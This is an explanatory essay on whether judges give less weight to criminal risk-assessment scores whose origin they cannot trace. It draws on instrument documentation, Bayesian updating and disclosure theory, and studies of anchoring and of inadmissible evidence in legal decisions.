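# Do judges discount risk scores they cannot trace?

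## Risk scores in court and what it means to rely on one

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a defendant is to face a new arrest or conviction, or to miss a court date. The score comes from a risk assessment instrument, which may be a questionnaire, a formula or a piece of software that turns facts about the defendant, such as age and past convictions, into points. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), which draws on interviews with judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, reports that nearly every American state uses such instruments for pretrial, sentencing or parole decisions. Judges often receive the score with little information about who built the instrument, how it works or how well it predicts, and people disagree about what judges then do with the score.

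Most of these instruments use conventional statistics, although they are often called artificial intelligence. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found only one working system that uses advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The mathematics is therefore seldom too hard to explain. When a judge cannot trace a score, it is more likely that the maker keeps the calculation private or that nobody has shared it with the judge.

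### How a score reaches the judge

After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial, and on what conditions. The judge usually receives the risk score in a short report. For the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely known pretrial instrument, the *PSA Scoring App* computes the scores, looks up the release conditions that local policy attaches to them, and prepares the report. The judge also considers the arguments of prosecutor and defense and the person's circumstances, among other things, according to *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, a leaflet on Fresno County's website.

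At sentencing, a risk score usually reaches the judge in the presentence investigation report, which is typically written by a probation officer and describes the offense and the defendant's character to help the judge choose a sentence. In Arizona, according to Prison Legal News' *Risk Prediction*, officers meet the offender, analyze the criminal record and send the judge a report that the judge need not follow. Pruss found that in some Pennsylvania counties the report already contains a risk assessment that she calls "black-box". Virginia and Pennsylvania also have statewide risk instruments, whose results reach the judge through the sentencing guidelines paperwork instead.

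How a risk score reaches the judge affects what researchers can measure. A probation officer who has seen a high score may describe the defendant more negatively because of it. A judge who follows the officer's account could then be influenced by the score without ever looking at it.

In all these settings the judge makes the final decision. *Assessing Risk* (2019), an article on how Virginia's judges use risk information, notes that states have made sentencing instruments advisory rather than presumptive or mandatory. Judges also have aims that no risk score measures, such as deterrence and retribution, so a judge can believe a score completely and still depart from it.

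### Four instruments

**COMPAS** is a commercial product created in 1998 by Northpointe, which became Equivant in 2017. It has modules for every stage from pretrial to parole. The main public document is its user manual, the *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019). The inputs come from criminal records and a questionnaire. The scale for general reoffending uses criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and signs of juvenile delinquency. The scale for violent reoffending uses current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance, and problems with work and schooling.

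Each scale outputs a decile from 1 to 10, which ranks the defendant within a comparison group. Deciles 1 to 4 are labeled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. A defendant with an 8 scored higher than roughly seven in ten of that group, which does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending. The manual prints a formula for the violence scale with only the letter *w* in place of the weights, and the company has since called the formula an informal description. The exact computation is a trade secret. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct it point to something close to a linear regression, that is, a weighted sum.

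The foundation now called Arnold Ventures built the **Public Safety Assessment (PSA)** from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to the University of New Mexico's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. The PSA uses nine factors, which cover age, the current charge, past convictions, past incarceration and missed court dates. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* lists the factors used for each prediction. The score for missing court uses only four: a pending charge at the time of arrest, any prior conviction, a missed hearing in the past two years, and an older missed hearing.

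The judge gets two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear and one for a new arrest, and in some cases a flag for violence. The weights are public and based on odds ratios, which measure how much a factor multiplies the odds of the outcome. The developers rounded them to make scoring easier (Stanford Law School, 2019), and a defense lawyer can recompute the result by hand. Each jurisdiction writes its own table of release conditions for each score, so the same PSA score can come with different recommendations in different counties.

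**Virginia's Nonviolent Risk Assessment** comes from a public body, the state's sentencing commission. The National Center for State Courts validated it independently, and Virginia adopted it statewide in 2002. It is used for certain drug and property felonies to identify people who can safely avoid state prison. *Assessing Risk* lists five factors in the larceny version: age at the offense, gender, prior adult felony convictions, prior adult incarcerations, and whether the person was under legal restraint, such as probation, at the time.

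The instrument produces a points total on a worksheet. The worksheet recommends an alternative to prison for offenders who score below a cutoff, and the ordinary guideline sentence stands for those who score above it. The commission chose the cutoff that would divert 25% of eligible offenders if every judge followed the recommendation, so the line between "low risk" and the rest is partly a policy target. The instrument and the results of its testing are public.

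**Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument** also comes from a state sentencing commission, and courts have had to use it since July 2020. The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument methodology* describes the development sample of 131,055 offenders sentenced in 2004–2006 and lists the seven factors scored: age, gender, number of prior convictions, type of prior offenses, type of current offense, multiple current convictions, and any juvenile adjudication. A score below 5 is low risk, and a score of 12 or more is high risk. According to the Code's *Preliminary provisions*, about 18% of offenders fall in the low group and 4% in the high group.

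Oddly, the state publishes the factors, the scales, the reoffending rates at each score and the validation reports, but withholds the score itself from the judge. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation-general*, the sentencing form for a low-risk or high-risk offender carries only the words "Additional Information Recommended", without indicating which group the person belongs to. The form carries no such note for anyone else.

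### Four ways a score can be hard to trace

"Unclear origin" runs together several kinds of ignorance, and they deprive a judge of different things.

*Unknown maker.* The judge cannot tell who built the instrument, why, or what interest they had in the result. The score at a sentencing hearing may come from a tool designed to help probation offices plan supervision, not to inform sentencing.

A judge who doesn't know what went into a risk score cannot check those facts for errors or avoid counting the same fact twice. If prior convictions raised the score and the judge then lengthens the sentence because of them, the defendant is punished for them twice. No one can rule out an improper input, either. In Wisconsin's Loomis case, the defendant objected to a COMPAS score because he was worried about its use of gender.

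When a score's weights are unknown, the judge knows which factors went into it but not how much each contributed. Suppose two defendants have the same high score, one mainly because he is nineteen and the other mainly because of past violence. The total alone does not show this difference, yet many judges would want to treat the two differently, since youth can both raise the risk of reoffending and lessen blame.

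Without test results, a judge cannot tell how often people with a given risk label reoffend. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) split the 45,852 offenders in its test data into a lower-risk and a higher-risk half. In the lower-risk half, 15% reoffended, compared with 52% in the higher-risk half. A judge who saw only the words "high risk" might well guess a figure far above 52%. Virginia's labels correspond to different rates. Among drug offenders there, 12% of the low-risk group and 44% of the higher-risk group had a new felony conviction within three years of release.

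By this count, COMPAS is less opaque than its reputation suggests. Its maker is known, its inputs are known in outline, and outsiders have tested it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial instruments, including COMPAS and the PSA, with accuracy figures from 0.64 to 0.73 on a scale (the "area under the curve") where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. COMPAS's weights, however, are not public. For the PSA, Virginia's instrument and Pennsylvania's, a judge who looked could close all four gaps.

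Few judges look up what the state publishes about a risk score, though, and those publications are a poor guide to what judges know. Pennsylvania is the clearest example. *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (Goldrosen and Strange, 2025) describes a decade of development there, with multiple public hearings and reports. State rules also called for six months of training before the start date, but the pandemic disrupted the information campaign. Although the instrument was fully traceable on paper, Pruss found that judges commonly did not know what it did or where to find its recommendations. One had wondered whether they would come by email or as "a winter weather alert".

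Judges can react only to what they know or believe about a score. Comparing courts that use a published instrument with courts that use a proprietary one therefore reveals little about whether judges discount scores they cannot trace, unless someone also asks the judges what they know about the instrument.

### Agreement and reliance

Agreement is the share of decisions that match what the score recommends, whatever the reason for the match. Reliance is the change in a decision caused by seeing the score, compared with the decision the judge would have made without it. Across many cases the definition becomes a subtraction, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

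reliance = P(decision matches the score | score shown) − P(decision matches the score | score not shown)

In an invented example, judges who see the score decide in line with it in 75% of cases. Without the score, the same judges would have made decisions that matched it in 68% of the same cases. Agreement is 75%, and reliance is the difference between the two rates, 7 percentage points.

The 68% is less surprising given that judges and the instrument use much of the same information. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's framework, the instrument predicts from recorded facts, called *X*, such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge's decision also depends on *X*, along with information the instrument lacks (remorse, a gang tattoo) and noise such as fatigue. Because they share *X*, both will usually rate a young man with six convictions and two missed hearings as a bad risk. Their decisions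 can therefore match without the score having influenced the judge.

A decision that departs from the score or its attached recommendation is an override. Judges can also override a score often and still be influenced by it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that decisions match the score 40% of the time when judges see it and 25% when they do not. These judges override the score in most cases, yet seeing it raises the match rate by 15 percentage points, more than twice the increase in the first example.

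Courts and commissions mostly publish agreement rates, because they can count agreement from their own files. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) has a chapter on "concurrence" with the sentencing guidelines, meaning agreement with them. *Assessing Risk* reports that 42% of Virginia's low-risk offenders received an alternative sentence, which is also an agreement rate. Reliance is harder to measure because no court can decide one case both with and without the score, so researchers have to find or create a comparison group.

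The formula requires a rule for which decision matches a given score. Virginia's cutoff and the local tables used with the PSA provide one, but a COMPAS decile of 6 does not indicate jail or release, so a researcher has to pick a threshold, and the result will depend on that choice. The formula also averages across judges. If one judge moves toward the score and another moves away from it by the same amount, measured reliance is zero even though the score changed both judges' decisions.

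Discounting means giving a score less weight because its origin or method is unknown. The discount is the difference between how much judges rely on a score when they can trace it and how much they rely on it when they cannot. If a score moved judges by 12 points when they could trace it and by 7 when they could not (again, invented numbers), the discount would be 5 points. If the score did not move them at all when they could not trace it, they would be disregarding it.

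### The two views

According to the **discounting view**, judges give untraceable scores less weight than traceable ones, or none. This is plausible because judges routinely ask where evidence came from, and they probably do the same when the evidence is a number. If the method behind a score is a trade secret, lawyers also cannot test it through cross-examination, as they would a witness's testimony.

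Few authors state outright that judges discount risk scores they cannot trace. *Assessing Risk* comes closest. It criticizes places that have paid less attention than Virginia to vetting, openness and treatment options, and describes the result as "a judicial lack of reliance on risk information, if not outright hostility". But it attributes this to thin resources as well as poor vetting, so it supports the claim only in part. The same article quotes a concurring judge in an Iowa appeal, State v. Guise, who objected to courts receiving "mere conclusions" with no statistics to explain them. That opinion is about what the law permits, not how judges treat such conclusions in practice. The claim also gets little support from a Virginia judge who paid little attention to the worksheets and added "I also don't go to psychics", because the instrument that judge dismissed was public.

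On the **reliance view**, judges let scores influence their decisions whether or not they can trace the scores, because hearings are short, future risk is hard to judge, and a score provides an answer. A judge who releases a defendant despite a high score also knows that the score will still be in the file if something goes wrong. These pressures apply even if the judge doesn't trust the instrument or think about where it came from.

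The Pennsylvania Bar Association took a similar position during the dispute over that state's instrument. It urged the commission to keep the scores from judges, arguing that "the lack of a concrete number would be less prejudicial to defendants". The commission agreed and removed the scores from the form. The association was plainly worried that a visible number would sway judges. But the instrument's workings were public, so the association's argument does not extend to the claim that an untraceable number would sway them just as much. Pruss, who does not share the reliance view, thinks it is widespread among researchers. She writes that studies tend to assume, "with no empirical basis", that officials follow these instruments uncritically.

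The judges Pruss interviewed ignored a published instrument, mostly because they found it unhelpful, so her study also does not show that judges discount scores because they cannot trace them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They leave open how judges' responses vary, so their work also supports neither side.

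The two views can both be right in their moderate forms. An untraceable score might move judges by 4 points and a traceable one by 9, in which case judges discount the untraceable score but still rely on it. The views conflict only in their strong forms, where one predicts zero reliance on untraceable scores and the other predicts equal reliance on both kinds. If judges ignore all scores, the reliance view is wrong and the discounting view gains no support, because judges are not giving untraceable scores less weight than traceable ones.

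## How much weight a score of unknown origin deserves

A judge who cannot trace a risk score has to decide how far to move an estimate in response to a number that may mean nothing. Economists and statisticians have studied this problem in other settings, and their answer gives a benchmark. The benchmark is needed to tell whether a judge who moves an estimate by 5 points has discounted the score too much or too little, though it does not describe what judges actually do.

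### A score of known quality

Suppose a judge has read the file and thinks the defendant has a 30% chance of rearrest. This is the judge's prior, the estimate held before seeing the score. The judge then sees a score that corresponds to a 70% chance. The new estimate should be:

new estimate = prior + w × (score − prior)

The weight *w* runs from 0, where the judge ignores the score, to 1, where the judge adopts it outright. It depends on who is likely to be further from the truth:

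w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance of the judge's own uncertainty and σ² is the variance of the score's error, where variance is the average squared distance from the truth. If the judge's estimate and the score are each typically off by 15 percentage points, *w* is 225/450, or 0.5, and the new estimate is 50%. If the judge is typically off by only 10 points and the score by 20, the judge should give the score a weight of 0.2 and move to 38%.

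This is the textbook rule for normally distributed quantities, covered in graduate notes such as Liang (2022), *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 100%, so the normal curve is only an approximation here, though a decent one away from the extremes.

The rule also assumes that the judge's error and the score's error are unrelated, which is doubtful in court because both usually start from the same criminal record. If the two errors have covariance *c*, a measure of how far they move together, the weight becomes:

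w = (τ² − c) / (τ² + σ² − 2c)

If a judge's estimates are typically off by 15 points and a risk score is typically off by 20, the score deserves a weight of 0.36 when their errors are unrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the weight falls to 0.23, because the score partly repeats what the judge already thought. A judge who doesn't know the score's inputs can't tell which weight is closer to right.

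### A score that might be noise

Now suppose the judge cannot find out whether anyone tested the instrument. Let *q* be the probability that the score is as informative as before. Otherwise the score is noise, spread over the scale just as real scores are but unrelated to the defendant.

Suppose *q* is 0.6. The right estimate is 50% if the score is informative and still 30% if it is noise. The judge doesn't know which is true, so the best estimate is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 30% = 42%. In general, the weight on the score falls from *w* to *q·w*, here from 0.5 to 0.3.

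A rational judge would therefore partly discount a score that can't be traced. The judge in the example should move 12 points instead of 20. A judge should ignore the score only if sure that it is noise or already sure about the defendant, and should give it full weight only if they have no doubts about the instrument.

Noor and Yang (2026) derive a more general version of this rule in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*. They list the conditions that define Bayesian updating (revising beliefs by the laws of probability) and show that one of them amounts to complete trust in the source. Without that condition, a person still follows Bayes' rule, but applies it to a mixture of the stated source and some alternative. So a judge who gives an untraceable score less weight need not be making a mistake. Noor and Yang also cite an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95% of subjects behaved as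 though they did not completely trust their source of information.

The simple version depends on "noise that looks the same", meaning that seeing the score gives the judge no hint about whether it is informative. In Noor and Yang's version, trust in a signal can change once it arrives. They compare two text messages asking for money, one from a relative and one from an acquaintance. The acquaintance's message is much less likely to be genuine because acquaintances so rarely ask for money.

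Risk scores can work the same way. Suppose a worthless instrument would produce every number from 0 to 100 equally often, while an informative one would usually land near the judge's own estimate. A score of 70% should then lower the trust of a judge who expected 30%. With both errors at 15 points, *q* drops from 0.6 to about 0.32, and the judge's new estimate is 36.5% rather than 42%. A score of 40% would raise *q* to about 0.72. It follows from ordinary probability that the judge should trust scores more when they agree with the judge's own estimate, although this looks like confirmation bias from the outside.

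The right discount also depends on what the judge suspects is wrong with the score. Noor and Yang consider an undisclosed flaw that sometimes swaps one signal for another. If a clerical fault turned one in ten "low" results into "high" and one in ten "high" results into "low", four-fifths of the signal would survive. A judge who thought there was an even chance of such a fault should act as if trusting the score with probability 0.9, which is a small discount even though the doubt sounds serious.

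A biased source calls for a different response. Noor and Yang describe a sender who wants the receiver to believe one thing and so sends the same signal whatever the truth is. A judge might similarly suspect that an instrument's maker prefers to rate people as high risk, because a released defendant who reoffends embarrasses everyone involved, while nobody finds out that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. If the judge thinks the instrument is either honest or rates everyone high, the judge should discount a "high" score but give a "low" score full weight, because only an honest instrument could have produced it.

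### Where the judge's trust should come from

An obvious starting point for estimating *q* is the quality of risk assessment instruments in general. Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*, compare "source-aware" learners, who see a signal and the process that produced it, with "source-blind" learners, who see only the signal. A source-blind learner should treat each signal as if it came from the average source, so differences among the sources don't matter to that learner as long as the average stays the same.

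A source-blind judge can therefore still learn something from a score, as long as the average instrument is informative. The six pretrial instruments in the review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite all ranked defendants better than chance, which is a reason not to set *q* near zero. But researchers tend to test the well-known instruments, and an obscure one that a probation office adopted years ago might be much worse.

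Immorlica and colleagues also prove that learners who can't see where signals come from can catch up with those who can by gathering more signals, and they bound how many more. This won't help a judge much, since a judge usually has only one score per outcome for each defendant. The proof assumes there are no "fake" sources, whose signals point the wrong way. If fake sources are common enough, their signals cancel out the genuine ones, and a signal becomes worthless to someone who can't tell which kind of source it came from. A judge would then be rational to disregard an untraceable score, but only if many instruments ranked dangerous defendants as safe, and there is little reason to expect that.

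When a score is easy to trace, the judge should usually trace it before deciding how far to discount it. Suppose the judge in the first example would detain anyone whose risk exceeds 45%. At the current estimate of 42%, the judge would release the defendant. Tracing the score would move the estimate to 50% (with probability 0.6) or back to 30%, so there is a 60% chance that it would change the decision. For a published instrument such as the PSA, tracing might take an afternoon, and the judge could use the findings in every later case.

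The 45% line also makes discounting harder to measure. The traceable score raises the judge's estimate to 50%, which leads to detention. The untraceable score raises it to only 42%, which leads to release, the same decision the judge would have made without a score. An observer who saw only the decision would conclude that the judge had disregarded the untraceable score, even though it raised the estimate by 12 points. A partial discount can therefore look like disregard in any single case, although across many cases with different priors the score would change some decisions.

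### Silence as a bad sign

Sometimes the maker of an instrument could have told the judge more about it but chose not to. The argument so far does not cover this case, because it treats missing information as accidental. When the maker chose to stay silent, the silence is itself evidence, as two economists showed for ordinary products in 1981.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller who knows how many apples are in a box that can hold up to 100. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Sellers who anticipate this do best by stating the true number. Grossman shows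 that this holds even for a monopolist, who has no competitors.

The same unraveling could happen with risk assessment instruments. Suppose five makers have instruments that deserve weights of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If none of them publishes test results, judges give each instrument the average weight of 0.3. The two best makers then publish, because their instruments deserve more. The average of the remaining three is 0.2, so the maker at 0.3 publishes too. That lowers the average to 0.15, so the maker at 0.2 publishes. Only the worst maker hasn't published, and judges can infer that its instrument is the worst. In the running example, its score would move the estimate from 30% to 34%.

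Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gives a short proof for a salesman who may hide data but cannot misreport it. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he hides something only if the buyer will then rate the product at least as highly as the facts warrant. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, and can't overrate some products without underrating others. Since the salesman would have revealed the facts about any product the buyer underrates, hiding gains him nothing. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavorable, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism."

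This is the best theoretical support for the strong form of the discounting view. If the worst instrument on the market is pure noise, and only the worst makers disclose nothing, a judge should give no weight to a score whose maker discloses nothing.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few facts, which is closer to a judge's position in a short hearing. The salesman then reports his most favorable facts, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the weakest of these. A judge who receives a brochure with two good validation studies could reasonably suppose that any other studies were less favorable, which is a much milder inference than assuming the instrument is the worst available.

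People seem to fall short of this skepticism. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the argument with a simple laboratory game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers were "insufficiently skeptical" about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback.

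Judges get little feedback of that kind. They may hear about a released defendant who is rearrested, but they never learn what a detained defendant would have done, and a single rearrest is weak evidence of whether an instrument works. If judges reason like the receivers in the experiment, they will give silent makers' scores more weight than they deserve. But the receivers were playing a game with a sender, and judges are professionally trained to ask what the other side has left out. The experiment is a reason to expect too little skepticism from judges, but it did not measure how skeptical judges are.

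### When the maker has a commercial reason for secrecy

The disclosure argument depends on conditions that may not hold for a risk score. Grossman assumes that disclosures are truthful and that making and checking them costs almost nothing. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding information.

The cost condition fails for an instrument's weights, because a competitor could copy the exact computation behind COMPAS if Equivant published it. A better formula is more worth copying, so the maker of a good instrument may have more reason for secrecy than the maker of a bad one. Both can claim a trade secret, so a judge learns little from the claim. Suppose that 60% of instruments are sound and the rest are worthless, and that makers hide the weights of 80% of the sound ones and 90% of the worthless ones. Secrecy should then lower *q* only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the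 estimate in the running example from 42% to about 41%.

A company can, however, publish how often people with each score reoffended without revealing its formula. Suppose makers of sound instruments withhold these results 20% of the time and makers of worthless ones 90% of the time. Withholding them then lowers *q* to 0.25 and the estimate to 35%. Trade secrecy is therefore a reasonable excuse for hidden weights but a poor one for missing accuracy figures. The excuse mostly holds for COMPAS, because outsiders have tested it.

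Grossman also discusses products whose quality is too expensive to describe or check. A car's construction is hard to assess, but anyone can see whether the car breaks down. The seller can therefore offer a warranty against breakdowns, and buyers can be suspicious of a seller who doesn't. A risk score vendor could similarly guarantee that, say, 40–50% of people in its highest-risk group will be rearrested within two years. The comparison is imperfect because Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality, whereas rearrest rates also depend on the police, supervision and whom judges release. A vendor with a good instrument could therefore sensibly refuse to guarantee a rate.

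The bigger difficulty is that a county or state agency, not the judge, usually chooses the instrument and pays for it. The maker may have shown that agency a full set of test results that never reached the courtroom. If the agency is satisfied, the maker has little to gain from persuading individual judges, so it faces little of the pressure that forces Grossman's seller to disclose.

Judges also often can't tell whether anyone is withholding information. A Pennsylvania judge who had never seen the state's published reports would be wrong to take the lack of information as a bad sign. In other cases, the maker may have no results to share because nobody has tested the instrument on local defendants. That would be a reason to lower *q*, but not to assume the worst.

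Extreme skepticism is therefore warranted only when the judge knows that the maker has test results and has refused to release them. For most untraceable scores, a partial discount is better, and it should be larger when the accuracy figures are missing than when only the weights are missing.

### Four patterns to look for

The table shows four ways actual judges might treat these scores, using the running example's prior of 30% and score of 70%. The last column shows what should happen if the judge later learns that the untraceable score is as good as the traceable one. The 58% figure is invented.

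| Pattern | Estimate after a traceable score | Estimate after an untraceable score | Estimate after learning that the untraceable score is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight to any score | 30% | 30% | Stays at 30% |
| Less weight to untraceable scores | 50% | 42% | Rises to 50% |
| Equal weight | 50% | 50% | Stays at 50% |
| More weight to untraceable scores | 50% | 58% | Falls to 50% |

A judge who gives no weight to any score may think that statistics about groups have no place in a decision about one person. Better documentation won't change this judge's behavior. A researcher who looked only at untraceable scores could easily mistake this judge for one who objects to secrecy, because neither would change their estimate of a defendant's risk after seeing such a score.

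Under the formula, judges should give less weight to a score they cannot trace, and the size of the discount depends on how likely they think the score is to be informative. A judge who puts that chance at 60% should move 60% as far as for a traceable score. If a traceable score would move a judge 20 points, a judge who is 90% confident in the instrument should move 18, and one who moves only 12 is discounting too much. To check this, a researcher has to ask judges how much they trust the instrument as well as how risky they think the defendant is.

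Equal weight can come from two quite different habits. Some judges may never wonder where the number came from. Others may assume that the court system would not put an untested score in front of them, so that their *q* is close to 1 even though they have traced nothing. The second habit is reasonable if the court does in fact vet its instruments. News that nobody had tested the score should bring the second kind of judge back toward 30%, while the first kind would stay at 50%. (Experiments on anchoring, the pull of a number on later judgments, raise the further question of whether anyone can go all the way back.)

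Judges might also give an untraceable score *more* weight, because a number from undisclosed software looks more authoritative than one from a checklist that adds up points for age, past convictions and missed hearings. Or they may not realize how much the score overlaps with their own reasoning. Seeing the inputs can show a judge that the score mostly counts facts already in the file, and such a score often deserves less weight, as in the drop from 0.36 to 0.23 above. A researcher who found only that judges relied more on the secret score could not tell which explanation was right.

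## Whether judges can set aside a number they know to be worthless

A judge who decides that a risk score deserves no weight may still estimate the defendant's risk as higher than if the score had never been in the file. This would be an example of anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration of anchoring in 1974. People spun a wheel of fortune that landed on 10 or 65, said whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. Those who had spun 65 gave higher estimates, although the wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations.

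The strong form of the discounting view assumes that judges can read a number, dismiss it, and decide as if they had never seen it.

### The dice experiment

*Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences*, published in 2006 by the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, reports the most extreme test with lawyers. Englich (2006) describes the procedure in *Blind or Biased?* Participants read a file about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant parts of the penal code. They then rolled dice to determine the prosecutor's sentencing demand and wrote the result on their questionnaires. The researchers had loaded the dice so that the demand was always either three or nine months on probation. The participants then chose a sentence.

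Participants who rolled the high number gave longer sentences, even though 79% of all participants said the demand was irrelevant to their decision. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) puts the difference at 0.80 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If sentences follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen participant who rolled nine would give a longer sentence than one who rolled three about 71% of the time, compared with 50% if the dice had no effect. But with only 52 participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.4, so the true effect could be small or very large.

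The 52 participants were junior lawyers with some first experience of criminal cases, not judges. A companion experiment tested practicing judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience. They read the same shoplifting file and saw the same demands of three or nine months, but were simply told in the instructions that the number was random. They also gave longer sentences after the higher number. The effect was 0.71 with 39 participants, and the lower end of its confidence interval was barely above zero.

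Each experiment therefore has a weakness that the other only partly makes up for. The judges and prosecutors might not have believed that the number was random, which is why the researchers used dice with the junior lawyers. The junior lawyers could hardly doubt it, but they had much less practice at deciding cases. About a fifth of them did not call the number irrelevant, even though they had just rolled it. They could account for the whole effect only if their answers shifted about five times as much as the average participant's.

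Numbers from an unqualified person have also influenced judges' sentences. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe an experiment in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand of 12 months, a gap about a third as large as the difference between the demands. The student's demand was less clearly worthless than a roll of the dice, because a judge might suppose that the experimenters had given the student a sensible number.

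Englich reports that across these studies, experienced judges gave sentences that were just as biased as those of junior lawyers, and differed only in feeling more certain about them. So a judge's confidence that a score had no influence is poor evidence that it had none.

### Evidence that judges must ignore

Judges regularly have to disregard information they already know. A judge who rules evidence inadmissible has usually heard it, and in a trial without a jury the same judge may then decide the case. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) gave judges hypothetical cases with and without the inadmissible information to test whether they could disregard it.

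The judges had trouble ignoring information such as a party's demands in a settlement conference, conversations protected by attorney-client privilege, and some off-limits information at sentencing. It influenced their decisions even when the researchers reminded them that it was inadmissible or the judges had ruled it inadmissible themselves. Bystranowski and colleagues calculate from this article that sums of money in inadmissible evidence had effects of 0.58 and 0.86, close to the result with the dice.

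Judges did manage to ignore evidence that the police had obtained by violating a defendant's right to counsel. When deciding whether there had been probable cause for a search, they also managed to ignore what the search had turned up. *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), a blog post about the research, reports that in a case with a suppressed statement, 17.7% of the judges who had not heard the statement convicted the defendant, compared with 20.7% of those who had. The difference was not statistically significant.

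A verdict can hide a small shift in a judge's view that the amount of a damages award can reveal. A judge who became somewhat more convinced of guilt after hearing the statement, but still had a reasonable doubt, would acquit either way. Judges may still be able to disregard information when the rule is familiar and important enough. Criminal judges deal with improper questioning and disputed searches all the time, so they may have practice in separating the issues.

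A meta-analysis quoted in Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* found that inadmissible evidence has a small but robust effect on jurors, which instructions to disregard it do not fully remove. When the evidence favored the prosecution, the instructions worked less well if they gave no reason or said that the evidence was illegally obtained. Likewise, a judge who knows why a score is unreliable, such as that it failed a local test, might find it easier to ignore than a judge who knows only that its use is discouraged. None of these studies tested this with risk scores.

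Unlike a dice roll, inadmissible evidence is often informative. A privileged conversation may reveal exactly what happened, but the law forbids its use for reasons other than accuracy. A judge who fails to ignore it breaks a rule but may get closer to the truth. An untraceable score could be noise, like a dice roll, or a decent prediction. If it still influences a judge who resolves to ignore it, the cause might be anchoring or a lingering belief that the score could be right.

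### The pooled evidence

Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies of anchoring in legal decisions, with 93 effect sizes and 8,549 participants, about a quarter of whom were legal professionals or law students. They analyzed two study designs separately. The first compared people who saw a number with people who saw none, which matches the definition of reliance. The second, used in the dice experiment, compared people who saw a high number with people who saw a low one. The second design usually gives larger effects because the two numbers shift judgments in opposite directions. The table shows the results in standard deviations.

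| Group of results | Number vs. no number | High vs. low number |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| All studies, corrected for publication bias | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Legal professionals and law students | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Laypeople | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Irrelevant or inadmissible numbers | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Numbers from a party to the case | 0.57 | 1.08 |

The correction accounts for studies with weak results that journals may have rejected or researchers may never have submitted. If every study were published, the results of small ones should scatter evenly around the average. When small studies with weak results seem to be missing, a method called trim-and-fill adds imaginary ones to restore the balance. Here it added 14 results to each design and reduced both averages by about a third. If sentences for the same case had a standard deviation of 3 months, the corrected figure of 0.40 would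 mean that seeing the number moved the average sentence by 1.2 months.

This correction is rough because trim-and-fill works badly when the true effect differs from study to study, as it almost certainly does here. Also, the few unpublished results that Bystranowski and colleagues found were not consistently weaker than the published ones. In the first design, the unpublished results averaged 0.73 and the published ones 0.54. The anchoring effect in law is probably real but smaller than the famous experiments suggest.

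Nobody seems to have published an attempt to replicate the dice experiment directly, or a challenge to its data. The best recent evidence comes from studies of more ordinary numbers. *Combined anchoring* (2021) reports a preregistered experiment (the researchers committed to their plan in advance) in which recommendations from both the prosecution and the defense influenced the decisions of 475 German law students. This result makes it harder to dismiss anchoring in court as a product of small samples, but a lawyer's recommendation, unlike a dice roll, is legitimate to consider.

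Evidence on anchoring from outside the law is mixed. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found a large average effect, even after correcting for publication bias. It also found weak or no effects when people came across a number without comparing it with anything. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reviewed 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept. Early results in that field were strong, but later ones were weaker and less consistent.

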